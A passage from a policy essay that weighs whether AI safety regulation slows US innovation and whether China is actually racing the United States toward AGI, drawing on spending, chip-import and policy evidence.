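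Whether the second assumption holds depends on the rule. Suppose a government requires two weeks of safety tests before each release. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measurements suggest, users would have models that handle tasks about 9% shorter than they otherwise could. The delay would not grow from one release to the next, because the company could continue its research during the tests. A six-month halt to all research would leave the country with models that handle tasks less than a third as long as they otherwise could.

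Abiri goes further and claims that good rules often speed up innovation, because companies know what is required of them. Most of the research he cites is about environmental rules. One review found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. That makes it plausible that moderate AI rules would do little harm, but cutting a car factory's pollution is not much like proving that an AI model can't help someone make a weapon.

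China is a more direct test. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, apparently to help its industry, but it kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict political censorship. Under those rules, its companies have stayed within months of the American frontier. They might have done better without the rules, but shortages of chips and money seem to have held them back much more.

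American companies' complaint about inconsistent rules is stronger. OpenAI and Google want federal law to override state law, because following many different laws costs a company more without necessarily making it any safer. This is a good argument for one national standard but not for having none, and the companies' proposals tend to leave the federal part voluntary.

The third assumption is the hardest to judge. Abiri argues that weak rules would help people use AI for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would eventually leave nobody able to control AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned Congress of grave threats from AI, but said an American pause would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values.

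Both can be right because they concern different policies. Rules that stop criminals from misusing American models make Americans safer even if China does nothing, but a unilateral pause would not stop China from building dangerous AI. The American Enterprise Institute made this point in October 2025, responding to a public call for a ban by noting that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence.

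### Is China running the same race?

If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, the race to AGI may be mostly among American companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), also by Chan, argues that Chinese companies are mainly competing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical products such as cars and robots. The Chinese government's AI Plus programme promotes AI in factories, schools and hospitals. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

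The difference in spending supports him. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while the four biggest American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But this doesn't show what China would do if it could, because its companies have less money and can't buy the best American chips, so efficiency is partly a necessity. Brookings names two important exceptions, the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba, who both talk about AGI.

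It is more revealing that when the United States agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have bought all the chips it could get. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if they were part of a secret national project.

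Official speeches are harder to interpret. In 2018 Xi Jinping told Party leaders that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology while warning of its unprecedented risks. Such language fits both a race to AGI and a plan to stop depending on American chips and software. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States.

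Still, China's leaders could decide to race within months if they became convinced that superintelligence was close, and an American sprint is one of the things most likely to convince them. In the first example, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. If American officials put the chance at 60% when it is really 20%, they will start a race that both countries would have preferred to avoid, and China's response will then seem to confirm their estimate.

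The United States could also win the race to AGI and still fall behind in using it. China made more progress than the United States on phones that can operate apps by themselves, and the Chinese company Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China also added over 540 gigawatts of electricity capacity that year, while American AI companies warned of power shortages. More safety shortcuts at American AI companies would not solve any of these problems. Chan recommends faster permits for power projects, support for openly available American models and more computing power for universities. He also wants the United States to keep its lead in frontier AI, but thinks it should consider common safety rules with China and a channel for sharing warnings about misuse.
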